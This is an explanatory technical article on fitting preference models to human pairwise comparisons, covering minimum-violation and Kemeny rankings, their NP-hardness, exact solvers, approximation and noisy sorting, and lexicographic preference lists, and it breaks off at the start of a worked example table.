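# Learning preference models from human pairwise comparisons: exact, statistical and neural methods

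## What a preference model is and two ways to fit one

A preference model is a rule, ranking or function that predicts which of two options a person would choose. The options can be almost anything, such as dishes, job offers, holiday flats or chatbot answers. The model is learned from a list of comparisons, each recording that a person preferred one option to another. Online shops use such models to recommend products, and AI developers use them to train language models to give responses that people like.

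Fitting means choosing, from a class of candidate models, the one that agrees best with the comparisons. The best model is usually defined either as the one with the fewest violations, which are comparisons that the model orders the wrong way round, or as the one under which the recorded choices were most probable. Exact methods mostly work with violations. They search a discrete space, such as all possible rankings, and if they finish, they return a model that is provably best. Statistical and neural methods mostly work with probabilities and adjust numerical scores step by step to improve a smooth objective.

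### Why people compare instead of rating

Asking people to compare two items can give more accurate results than asking them to rate each one, even though a comparison carries only one bit of information and a rating from 0 to 100 can carry far more. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this on workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each of seven tasks went to 100 people, who at random got either questions asking for a number or questions asking which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then sorted the numbers to turn them into comparisons and counted the mistakes (or, in two tasks with no right answer, the disagreements). Direct comparisons had the lower error and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for ratings, and the median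 times were 84 and 305 seconds. The difference was much smaller for advertising taglines, which are closer to a matter of taste, at 29% against 31%.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about taste. Fifteen experts both rated and compared paintings from a set of 150 Chinese works. Their rankings agreed more when built from comparisons (0.795) than from ratings (0.697), where 1 means identical rankings. A strict expert's 4 means something different from a generous expert's 4, but experts don't need a common scale to say which of two paintings is better. Comparisons alone give an order without fixed units, so Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings to place the paintings on a scale from 1 to 5.

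*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an old finding from psychology that people may choose A over B and yet give B the higher rating. A model fitted to comparisons therefore predicts comparisons and may be wrong about ratings.

### Orders, ties and cycles

A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B. Preferences are transitive if A ≻ B and B ≻ C always imply A ≻ C. Total and partial orders are both transitive and free of cycles. A total order ranks every pair of items, with no ties, while a partial order may leave some pairs unranked.

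When a person ranks neither option above the other, she may be indifferent, meaning that she finds them equally good, or the options may be incomparable for her, meaning that she can neither rank them nor call them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two hotels will take whichever adds a free breakfast, but ten euros added to one option will not decide the choice between the pyramids and the panda. Comparison data often don't show this difference, because a form that forces a choice records a winner in both cases.

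The difference matters for any model that works with scores. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) restates a result from economics that a numerical score can represent a person's strict preferences over a finite set of options if and only if two conditions hold. The first is that the person never prefers both A to B and B to A. The second is that if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C. Incomparability breaks the second condition. A person may think that saving the panda plus ten euros is not better than saving the pyramids, and that saving the pyramids is not better than saving the panda, yet still prefer saving the panda plus ten euros to just saving the panda. Indifference can break it too. The encyclopedia describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain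 of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but a person who dislikes sugar prefers the first cup to the last.

A cycle is a set of preferences such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Neither a ranking nor a single score per option can reproduce it. Cycles can arise without carelessness. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, three boxes each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ball. A person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and finds the balls otherwise equally attractive. Economists have often called cyclic preferences irrational, arguing that a stamp collector who had them would pay ten cents for each of three swaps and end up with her original stamp, thirty cents poorer. That argument works only if every swap is always worth some money to her. Even if cyclic preferences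 are irrational, a preference model has to predict the choices people actually make.

Cycles also turn up in pooled or noisy data. Suppose that people compare three options, A, B and C, ten times per pair:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | A preferred 7 times, B 3 times |
| B and C | 10 | B preferred 7 times, C 3 times |
| C and A | 10 | C preferred 6 times, A 4 times |

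The majorities form a cycle, and several different explanations fit these thirty comparisons. A single person may have weak but real cyclic preferences. Or she may have an ordinary ranking but have made enough mistakes to reverse the 6–4 result. Or ten people may each have answered once per pair, four of them with the ranking A, B, C, three with B, C, A and three with C, A, B. None of those ten has cyclic preferences, but their answers add up to exactly the table above. Methods differ in which of these explanations they can represent, and the three-option dataset is small enough to check each of them by hand.

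### From observed pairs to unseen ones

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, and people seldom compare them all. A model predicts the missing comparisons by assuming that preferences have some structure. A ranking assumes they are transitive, so from A ≻ B and B ≻ C it predicts A ≻ C, even if nobody compared A with C. A model that gives each option a score describes many pairs with a few numbers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, count n − 1 free parameters, one fewer than the number of options, because only differences between scores matter. The fifty paintings therefore need 49 numbers instead of 1,225 separate probabilities.

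This is why partial data can be enough. Zhao and colleagues had their experts compare only 612 of the 1,225 pairs in each category of painting. In a check on proxy data, 612 pairs gave almost the same ranking as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.986). The comparisons must still link all the options, directly or through other options. If the options split into two groups and nobody compares a member of one with a member of the other, the data cannot determine which group ranks higher.

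To predict preferences about options that appear in no comparison, a model needs attributes, which are describable features of an option such as price or colour. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's example, Alice compares 19 of the 120 possible pairs of whole-degree room temperatures from 10 to 25 °C. The fitted model computes a score from the temperature itself, so it can also score temperatures she never judged. Its accuracy on those temperatures depends on the class of models. Alice's true score has three peaks because she likes different temperatures for exercise, work and rest. A model that allowed only "warmer is better" or "cooler is better" would get many pairs wrong, however many comparisons she supplied.

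One can also learn a function without scores that takes two options and returns the preferred one. Such a function can represent cycles, but it has to learn transitivity from the data, which Benavoli and Azzimonti warn takes a great many comparisons.

### Two criteria and what they assume about error

People sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and chose the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. A person who gives their usual answer with probability 0.8, independently each time, would agree with themselves at this rate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). With this much noise, no sensible model will match every comparison, so choosing a fitting criterion means deciding which mismatches to accept.

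Minimising violations means choosing the model that orders the fewest comparisons the wrong way round, with all mismatches counted equally. The candidates come from a discrete class, such as all rankings of n options or all rules below a certain length. This criterion doesn't require a theory of error, but one theory does justify it. In the 18th century Condorcet supposed that each voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half. According to *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021), Young showed almost two centuries later that the most likely true ranking under this assumption is the one with the fewest disagreements.

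The reasoning is short, and Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, give a version of it. Suppose there are m comparisons, each correct with probability p and independent of the rest. If a ranking with v violations is the true one, the probability of seeing these data is

$$p^{\,m-v}(1-p)^{v}.$$

The logarithm of this is

$$m\log p \;-\; v\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Because p is above one half, the factor that multiplies v is positive, so a ranking with fewer violations always gives the data a higher probability. The exact value of p does not affect which ranking gives the highest probability. At p = 0.8, each extra violation divides the probability of the data by four.

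The weak point is the assumption that every comparison has the same error rate, p. In the repeated judgements of chatbot responses, people who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for "slightly better". The samples are small, but it is unsurprising that people waver more over close calls. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains why the ranking with the fewest violations can mislead when error rates differ from pair to pair. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only whether the comparisons between those two count as violations. Their order therefore depends entirely on their direct comparisons, even if one of them did much better against everything else.

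Maximising the likelihood allows the chance of error to vary between pairs. A probability model gives each pair a probability that the person will choose A over B, and fitting adjusts the parameters to make the product of the probabilities of all the recorded choices as large as possible. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best-known example, that probability is an S-shaped logistic function of the difference between the two options' scores. The person is about equally likely to choose either option when the scores are nearly equal, and rarely chooses the lower-scored option when they are far apart. A violation therefore lowers the likelihood more when the gap between the scores is larger.

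In exchange, the analyst has to assume a particular error distribution. Fang and colleagues note that the standard analysis also assumes that the outcomes are independent once the pairs are fixed, and that the choice of pairs does not depend on how good the options are. A tournament that matches winners with winners violates the last assumption.

Both criteria assume that contradictions are random errors around something stable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this assumption where people understand the question in the same way, hold lasting views and answer through a form that does not distort those views. They think many judgements about clear differences in quality meet these conditions. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, neither has made a mistake, but pooling their answers under either criterion treats part of their disagreement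 as noise.

### Why exact search is hard, and the programs that do it

NP-hardness is a better reason to expect this problem to be hard than the number of possible rankings. Three options have 6 possible rankings, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have more than two billion billion. But sorting a list of names also picks one order out of all possible orders, and computers do that in an instant.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms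 for them all. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which dates from 1971, according to Maier (2026) in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, and was still open in late November 2026.

Braverman and Mossel point out that finding the ranking with the fewest violations is NP-hard in the worst case, even when the data contain exactly one comparison for every pair. But when the comparisons reflect a true order with independent errors, their algorithm finds such a ranking in polynomial time with high probability.

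Many exact methods use a solver, a general program for logical or integer constraints. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. A user can use it to look for a ranking that violates at most k comparisons, lowering k until the solver proves that no such ranking exists. A MaxSAT solver does the optimisation directly. It treats some constraints as compulsory, assigns a penalty for breaking each of the others, and finds a solution with the smallest total penalty. For rankings, transitivity is compulsory and each comparison is breakable.

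Integer programming solvers minimise a weighted sum of variables, some or all restricted to whole numbers, subject to linear inequalities. They typically begin by allowing fractions, which quickly gives a bound on the best possible result, and then split the problem into cases. In answer set programming, the user writes if-then rules, and the solver returns the sets of conclusions that are consistent with the rules and justified by them. It can also search for the set with the lowest total penalty.

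### Options, attributes and comparisons as sources of cost

A preference problem can grow in more than one way, and measuring how running time increases with one kind of growth is a poor guide to the others. Adding options slows exact ranking more than other methods, because each new option multiplies the number of candidate rankings but adds only one parameter to a model with one score per option.

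The number of attributes matters when options are combinations of attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes describe 1,048,576 possible options and about 550 billion pairs, far too many to list, so methods that learn rules search over the attributes instead. That space is also large, since a person could order twenty attributes by importance in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10^18.

The number of comparisons often causes the least difficulty of the three. A million comparisons among fifty options can be summarized in a table of wins for 1,225 pairs, and finding a ranking or fitting one score per option from that table involves no more pairs than it would with a few thousand comparisons. For other methods, computation grows faster with the data. Benavoli and Azzimonti use Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution over possible score functions. The standard computation takes time proportional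 to the cube of the size of the training data, so doubling the data takes eight times as long. Established approximations reduce this growth to roughly linear.

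## Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons

A minimum-violation ranking is one with the fewest possible violations. Let $w_{ab}$ be the number of comparisons in which people preferred a to b. A ranking that places a above b incurs $w_{ba}$ violations on that pair, and the sum over all pairs is its total. The three-option dataset from the previous section allows only six rankings, few enough to check one by one:

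| Ranking | A and B | B and C | A and C | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |

The ranking A, B, C is best, contradicting 12 of the 30 comparisons. Six of those 12 come from placing A above C, although people preferred C in six of the ten comparisons between them.

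### Feedback arc sets and Kemeny rankings

People chose both ways on every pair, so any ranking violates at least the smaller of the two counts for each pair, which adds up to 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 violations here. Any further violations depend on the ranking. To count them, we can draw an arrow from the more popular option of each pair to the less popular one, weighted by the margin. The example has an arrow from A to B with weight 4, one from B to C with weight 4 and one from C to A with weight 2. The number of further violations is the total weight of the arrows that run from a lower-ranked option to a higher-ranked one.

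The task is then to remove every cycle by reversing arrows with the smallest possible total weight. Computer scientists call this the weighted feedback arc set problem (an arc is an arrow). In the example, reversing the arrow from C to A, which has weight 2, breaks the only cycle. This gives the 10 + 2 = 12 violations in the table.

If each person supplies a full ranking instead of separate comparisons, the same task is the Kemeny problem, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently, and a Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance to the rankings people gave. The ten people in the previous section's example had the rankings A, B, C (four people), B, C, A (three) and C, A, B (three). The ranking A, B, C differs from each of the other two on two pairs, so its total distance is 4 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12, the same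 as before. Conversely, Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that any given set of arrows can come from some collection of full rankings, provided that the margins are all even or all odd.

Kemeny rankings respect clear majorities in a way that adding up points does not. Bredereck (2009), in *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, gives an example with five voters, three of whom rank the candidates a, b, c and two b, c, a. Candidate a beats each rival by three votes to two, and the Kemeny ranking puts a first. But if a first place earns three points, a second two and a third one, b wins with 12 points to a's 11.

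Several rankings often tie for best. Fagiolo, Baioletti and Santucci (2026), in *Linear Ordering Problem*, study the same task in the form of reordering the rows and columns of a table so that the entries above the diagonal have the largest possible sum. They cite an analysis of 50 economic tables, each covering 44 to 79 industries. Only 7 of the tables had fewer than 500 best orders, and 21 had more than 500,000. Some industries had very different positions in different best orders. So although an exact method proves that no ranking has fewer violations than the one it returns, an option may have a different position in another equally good ranking.

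### The integer program and its MaxSAT form

A solver needs the ranking as a list of yes-or-no decisions. Let $x_{ab}$ be 1 if the ranking places a above b and 0 if it places b above a, so that $x_{ba} = 1 - x_{ab}$. The standard integer program, which Phung and Hamel (2025) give in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* in slightly different notation, is

$$\min \sum_{a<b} \left( w_{ba}\,x_{ab} + w_{ab}\,x_{ba} \right)$$

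$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{ab} + x_{bc} + x_{ca} \le 2 \quad \text{for all distinct } a, b, c.$$

The sum counts the comparisons that the ranking contradicts, taking each pair of items once. Each constraint rules out one cycle of three items by preventing its three variables from all equalling 1.

Forbidding cycles of three options also rules out longer cycles, so longer cycles need no constraints of their own. Suppose the decisions contained a cycle of four or more options that begins with a above b and b above c. If the decisions put c above a, then a, b and c form a cycle of three. If they put a above c, then skipping b leaves a shorter cycle, and the same argument can be repeated until it reaches a cycle of three.

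In MaxSAT the compulsory constraints are called hard clauses, and there is one expressing transitivity for each ordered triple:

$$\lnot x_{ab} \lor \lnot x_{bc} \lor x_{ac}.$$

In words, a is not above b, or b is not above c, or a is above c. The comparisons become soft clauses, which can be broken. In the example, the clause "A is above B" has weight 7 and the clause "A is not above B" has weight 3. The three pairs can be decided in 2³ = 8 ways. The hard clauses rule out the two cycles, leaving the six rankings.

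The bound that an integer programming solver gets by allowing fractions can be enough to prove a ranking best. Let the variables take any values between 0 and 1, and count only the margins. The cost in the example is then

$$4(1-x_{AB}) + 4(1-x_{BC}) + 2(1-x_{CA}).$$

Because the three variables add up to at most 2, the three brackets add up to at least 1. The total number of contradicted comparisons is smallest when the last bracket is 1 and the other two are 0, which gives 2. No ranking can contradict fewer, and A, B, C contradicts exactly 2, so it is optimal. On larger problems the fractional solution may not correspond to any ranking, although in Phung and Hamel's experiments the commercial solver Gurobi routinely reached a whole-number solution before splitting the problem into cases. They also warn that such solvers use rounded arithmetic and can stop at a slightly worse ranking on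 awkward inputs.

The number of constraints becomes a problem before the number of variables does. There is one variable per pair, and there are two constraints for every three options, one for each direction of the cycle:

| Options | Variables | Three-cycle constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 323,400 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 332,334,000 |

With ten times as many options, the program has about a thousand times as many constraints, and writing them all out can take as long as solving it.

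### Dynamic programming over subsets

Another exact method builds the ranking from the top and remembers the best order of every subset. If S is a set of options, let C(S) be the fewest violations possible among comparisons within S. Some option v must come last in S. Placing it there violates every comparison in which people preferred v to another member of S, however the others are arranged. This gives the recurrence

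$$C(S) = \min_{v \in S} \Big[\, C(S \setminus \{v\}) + \sum_{u \in S \setminus \{v\}} w_{vu} \Big].$$

In the example, the best order of A and B contradicts 3 comparisons, the best order of B and C contradicts 3, and the best order of A and C contradicts 4. For all three options, the best ranking with C last contradicts 3 + (6 + 3) = 12 comparisons, the best with A last contradicts 3 + (7 + 4) = 14, and the best with B last contradicts 4 + (3 + 7) = 14. The ranking that contradicts the fewest is therefore A, B, C, with 12.

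A set of n options has 2^n subsets. Twenty options have about a million, far fewer than the number of possible rankings. But thirty have about a billion and forty about a trillion, so the method needs too much memory and time for many more than thirty options.

*Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) reduces the number of subsets to consider when the data contain little conflict. The method starts from a quick ranking that contradicts at most five times as many comparisons as the best ranking. Both rankings then contradict few comparisons, so they can disagree on only a limited number of pairs, D. If k options lie above a given position in the quick ranking and below it in the best one, then k other options must have moved the opposite way, and all k² pairs between the two groups have changed order. Since k² is at most D, k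 is at most the square root of D. Only a few options near each position are therefore in doubt, and the recurrence can skip subsets that differ from the quick ranking anywhere else.

The resulting running time is the sum of a term exponential in the square root of the lowest possible cost and a term polynomial in n. The best ranking can therefore be found quickly when the data contain few contradictions, even if there are many options. Karpinski and Schudy also show that no algorithm for the weighted problem can replace the square root with a function that grows more slowly, unless a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of SAT is false.

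### From the first hardness proof to three voters

Peters traces the hardness results over almost four decades. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that the Kemeny problem is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the ordinary feedback arc set problem, in which some pairs have no arrow. A missing arrow represents a tied vote, which requires an even number of voters. In 2001 Dwork, Kumar, Naor and Sivakumar showed that the problem is hard with four voters or any larger even number, and asked whether it is also hard with three.

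An odd number of voters cannot tie, so every pair has an arrow. Such a graph is called a tournament, because it looks like the results of a competition in which everyone plays everyone else once. Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked in 1992 whether the feedback arc set problem is still NP-hard on tournaments. Two proofs in 2006 showed that it is. Alon removed the randomness from an earlier proof by Ailon, Charikar and Newman, and Conitzer found a direct construction. In 2019, Bachmeier and colleagues adapted Conitzer's construction to show that the problem is NP-hard with seven voters, but left the cases of three and five voters open.

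In July 2026 Peters proved that three voters are enough to make the problem hard. Adding two voters with opposite rankings doesn't change the margin between any two alternatives, so the problem is also hard for every larger odd number of voters. With two voters it is easy, because either voter's ranking is optimal.

The proof translates MAX CUT, a problem already known to be hard, into a ranking problem. MAX CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into a left group and a right group so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Peters represents each point by six equal blocks of options, numbered here from 1 to 6. Lower-numbered blocks beat higher-numbered ones by majority, except that 4 beats 1, 5 beats 2 and 6 beats 3. Every order of the blocks contradicts at least three of these fifteen majorities, and only two orders contradict exactly three: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5,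 6 and 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The first stands for "left" and the second for "right", so a ranking with few violations assigns every point to a side.

Each link of the network adds two options. One incurs fewer violations if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other if at least one end is on the right. Both savings occur only when the ends are on different sides. Every link between the two sides therefore lowers the minimum number of violations by the same amount, so a ranking with the fewest violations gives a division with the most links between the sides. Three voters can produce all the required majorities. Within the six blocks, their rankings are 1, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4; 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5; and 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 6.

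The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found this reduction. Peters first asked it about five voters, gave it the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and told it to avoid an approach he considered a dead end. After almost seven hours, it returned a complicated but correct reduction. After attempts to simplify that proof, and some notes from another model, Claude Fable 5, it solved the three-voter case in about four hours. Peters then worked with both models to shrink the construction, and formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same theorem, also by reduction from MAX CUT.

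The theorem shows that the difficulty does not depend on having many voters who disagree widely. It is much less informative about problems of ordinary size, because Peters makes each block contain 1000(n + 1)⁴ options for a network with n points. A network of ten points therefore becomes a ranking problem with more than 878 million options.

Madarasi shows that if more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair, sorting by majority gives the unique best ranking. If more than two thirds rank A above B and more than two thirds rank B above C, then more than one third do both, and so rank A above C. Fewer than two thirds can then rank C above A, so the required majority for that pair must favor A, and no cycle can form. For any fixed number of voters from three upwards, the problem is NP-hard once majorities of two thirds or less are allowed. The argument also depends on each voter giving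 a full ranking. When separate people judge separate pairs, their comparisons can form a cycle even if every majority is nine to one.

*Tournament Ranking* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for another easy case, tournaments with a particular block structure. The algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n⁵.

### Sizes that exact solvers can handle

In 2009 Bredereck could compute optimal rankings for real data with up to 30 candidates. The number of votes did not noticeably affect the running time. Solvers can now handle some problems with about a thousand candidates, but cannot finish others with fifty.

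Phung and Hamel reached a thousand options by settling most pairs before calling the solver. One of their rules uses the margin by which voters prefer x to y. Suppose that most voters prefer x to y, but the best ranking puts y above x with some other options in between. Moving y to just below x, or x to just above y, would correct that pair but reverse some pairs involving the options in between. If the margin is so large that at least one of these moves must reduce the number of contradicted comparisons, the ranking was not the best, so x must come before y. Each settled pair reduces the options that can lie between other pairs, so the rule can settle more pairs on the next pass. In a small example with eight options and four voters, their rules settled all 28 pairs without the solver.

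Another rule splits the problem into parts. If every option in one group beats every option in another by majority, every best ranking puts all of the first group first, so the solver can order the two groups separately.

The tests ran on a MacBook Air, with the solver limited to one processor thread and 300 seconds per problem. Of 2,400 artificial datasets with 100 options and 5 to 20 voters, the new method finished all but four, each with five voters whose rankings were almost random. The standard integer program, after the simple split into groups, also finished all but four, though usually more slowly. On about 5,300 real datasets with between 20 and roughly 1,000 options, the new method again finished all but four. For the most discordant datasets with more than 320 options, settling pairs, building the program and solving it took about 3.5 seconds on average.

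The standard program was much slower on the real data. For discordant datasets with 121 to 160 options, it took about 27 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for the new method. More than half of the 27 seconds was spent building the program. Phung and Hamel did not run the standard program on the datasets whose largest group had more than 200 options, because it often exceeded the time limit.

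These results depend on how much the voters agree. A further test with 500 options measured only how far the rules could break up the problem. At moderate disagreement the largest remaining group had 39 options on average, but at high disagreement it had 498, even though the rules had settled 95% of the pairs. The data were all complete rankings, so the tests do not show how the method performs when most pairs have no comparisons.

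The benchmarks that Fagiolo and colleagues list show how little the number of options reveals by itself. The last column counts the problems for which integer programming has proved an optimum:

| Type of data | Options | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Economic tables from 1959–1979 | 44–79 | 50 of 50 |
| Random numbers | 40–50 | 71 of 90 |
| Random numbers, some replaced by zero | 100–250 | 30 of 30 |
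| Tables built from random rankings | 100–200 | 0 of 75 |
| Artificially enlarged economic tables | 150–1,000 | 0 of 278 |

Replacing some entries with zero makes problems with 250 options easier than random problems with 50. Fagiolo and colleagues say that the share of zeros and the spread of the numbers both affect difficulty.

### Approximation with a guarantee

An approximation algorithm may not find the best ranking, but it guarantees one with at most a fixed multiple of the minimum number of violations. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, review several fast ones. When the data are full rankings, Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many others they beat, guarantees a factor of 4, and minimising the total number of places by which options move from their positions in the data guarantees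 a factor of 2. Ranking options by how often they lose, counting every comparison, guarantees a factor of 5. Phung and Hamel add methods that always respect the order of pairs the analyst already knows, and the best guarantee among these is a factor of 4.

On the three-option dataset, Copeland's method gives a three-way tie, since each option beats one other. An unlucky tie-break could produce C, B, A, the worst ranking. Ordering the options by fewest losses gives the optimal ranking A, B, C, since A loses 9 comparisons, B loses 10 and C loses 11.

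More elaborate algorithms achieve better factors. Bredereck cites 8/5 for a deterministic algorithm and 11/7 for a randomised one. Even these guarantees mean little when the data are noisy. Every comparison is violated by either a ranking or its reverse, but not both, so if the best ranking violates 40% of comparisons, the worst violates 60%, only 1.5 times as many. The three-option dataset is such a case, and all six of its rankings are within a factor of 11/7 of the best.

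In 2007, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found an approximation scheme for tournaments. For any ε above zero, it returns a ranking that contradicts at most 1 + ε times the minimum number of comparisons, in time polynomial in the number of options. However, Braverman and Mossel point out that the time is also doubly exponential in 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, a term such as 2^(2^(1/ε)) already has 309 digits. Bredereck judged the scheme impractical. Its importance is theoretical, because it shows that the problem is hard only when the exact minimum is required.

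### Noisy sorting

The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but when errors are random, the algorithm by Braverman and Mossel from the previous section very likely finds a minimum-violation ranking in polynomial time. They assume one comparison for every pair, each correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ. For any fixed γ above zero, the running time is $n^{O(\gamma^{-4})}$.

The proof first shows that the best ranking is very likely close to the true one. A ranking that reverses d pairs of the true order can do at least as well as the true order only if half or more of those d comparisons came out wrong, which has probability at most exp(−2dγ²). Many rankings are far from the true one, but this probability falls fast enough as d grows that very likely none of them is optimal. Braverman and Mossel conclude that no option in the best ranking is more than c log n places from its true position,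 where c is a constant proportional to γ⁻⁴.

The algorithm inserts the options one at a time in random order. It finds the approximate place of each new option by comparing it with blocks of already sorted options and taking the majority result in each block. Every option is then at most k = 4c log n places from its position in the new best ranking. Dynamic programming over the subsets that respect this limit finds that ranking in time proportional to n² × 2^(6k). With logarithms to base 2, 2^(6k) equals n^(24c), so n insertions give a running time of n^(24c + 3). Since c is proportional to γ⁻⁴, the 24c term in the exponent is too.

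In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) calculate from the proof that the exponent is roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴, where p is the error rate. If one comparison in ten is wrong, the exponent is about 270,000. By these bounds, the ordinary subset method, with its 2^n running time, would be faster for up to about six million options, and even that method is impractical for a hundred. In *Sorting from Noisy Information*, Braverman and Mossel (2018) reduce the growth of the exponent to slightly more than the inverse cube of γ, but the algorithm is still impractical.

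That paper also covers the easier case of several noisy full rankings of the same options. Averaging an option's positions across the rankings gives an estimate close to its true place, and more rankings make the estimate more accurate. The dynamic program then has fewer subsets to consider, and the running time approaches linear as the number of rankings grows.

An analyst who wants the true order rather than the minimum-violation ranking itself can use much faster algorithms. Geissmann and colleagues present RiffleSort, which takes time proportional to n log n when fewer than a quarter of the comparisons are wrong. It inserts options in batches that each double the length of the list, and repairs the local disorder after each batch. With high probability, every option ends up within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position, and the displacements sum to at most a constant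 multiple of n. Braverman and Mossel proved bounds of the same order for the minimum-violation ranking, and Geissmann and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on these orders, however long it runs. So under this error model, finding the exact minimum improves accuracy by at most a constant factor.

All of this assumes a comparison for nearly every pair. In *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017) point out that Braverman and Mossel's algorithm no longer runs in polynomial time when people compare only a small, random share of the pairs. Their algorithm first ranks the options by number of wins. For pairs that are clearly far apart, it replaces the observed results with an estimate of the probability that the better option wins. This removes much of the noise, and the algorithm then ranks the options again. Running several rounds takes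 time roughly proportional to n², and the number of wrongly ordered pairs is within logarithmic factors of the lowest any method can achieve. With N comparisons, that minimum is proportional to n³/N, so doubling the number of comparisons halves it.

The assumption about errors is harder to satisfy with preferences, because people are inconsistent when two options appeal to them almost equally. The same γ must hold for every pair, so it approaches zero as any two options become equally attractive, and the guarantees disappear. Weaker assumptions, such as strong stochastic transitivity, allow the error rate to rise as options get closer in the ranking.

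## Learning priority rules and conditional preferences over attributes

Twenty yes-or-no attributes describe about a million options, too many for exact methods to rank, but a rule over the attributes stays short however many options there are. Some rules order the attributes by priority, and others make the preference about one attribute depend on the values of others.

### Lexicographic lists

A lexicographic list orders attributes by importance and ranks the values of each one. When comparing two options, we prefer the one with the better value on the first attribute where they differ, regardless of the attributes further down the list. Dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

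In *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, Moussa and Liu (2019) give the example of a car buyer who looks first at body type (sedan over truck), then make (Toyota over Chevrolet), then colour (white, blue, black). This buyer prefers a medium-priced blue Toyota sedan to a cheap white Chevrolet sedan, because price is not on the list and make comes before colour. Two black Chevrolet trucks tie even if their prices differ.

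If a person's answers really follow a priority list, it takes few questions to find. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, put the number at n + log₂(n!) for n yes-or-no attributes, or about 81 questions for twenty attributes. An arbitrary ranking of the roughly one million options that twenty attributes produce would take more than 19 million questions. A priority list takes far fewer because one question can test many attributes at once. Suppose we already know which value of each attribute the person prefers, and want to find the most important of four attributes. We offer her one option with the better values of the first two attributes and the worse values of the other two, and a second option with the reverse. Her choice shows which pair contains the most important attribute, and one more question identifies it.

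Learning from comparisons that somebody else has chosen doesn't take much data either. The number of random comparisons needed to get close to the best model in a class is usually measured by the class's VC dimension, and grows in proportion to it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of pairs on which the models can produce every possible combination of answers. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, prove that the VC dimension of lists over n yes-or-no attributes is exactly n. It is at least n because one can take n pairs, one for each attribute, that differ only on that attribute, and get any combination of answers by choosing the preferred values. It is at most n because every list can be written as a weighted sum of the attributes, and such sums also have a VC dimension of n. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, the first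 attribute always outweighs the other two together.

### A greedy algorithm for error-free comparisons

Booth and colleagues' running example is a person choosing a computer by its type, its colour and whether its DVD drive can write discs or only read them. Suppose that, other things being equal, she prefers laptops to desktops, yellow to black and writers to readers. We want to know which attribute matters most to her, and have four comparisons:

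| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
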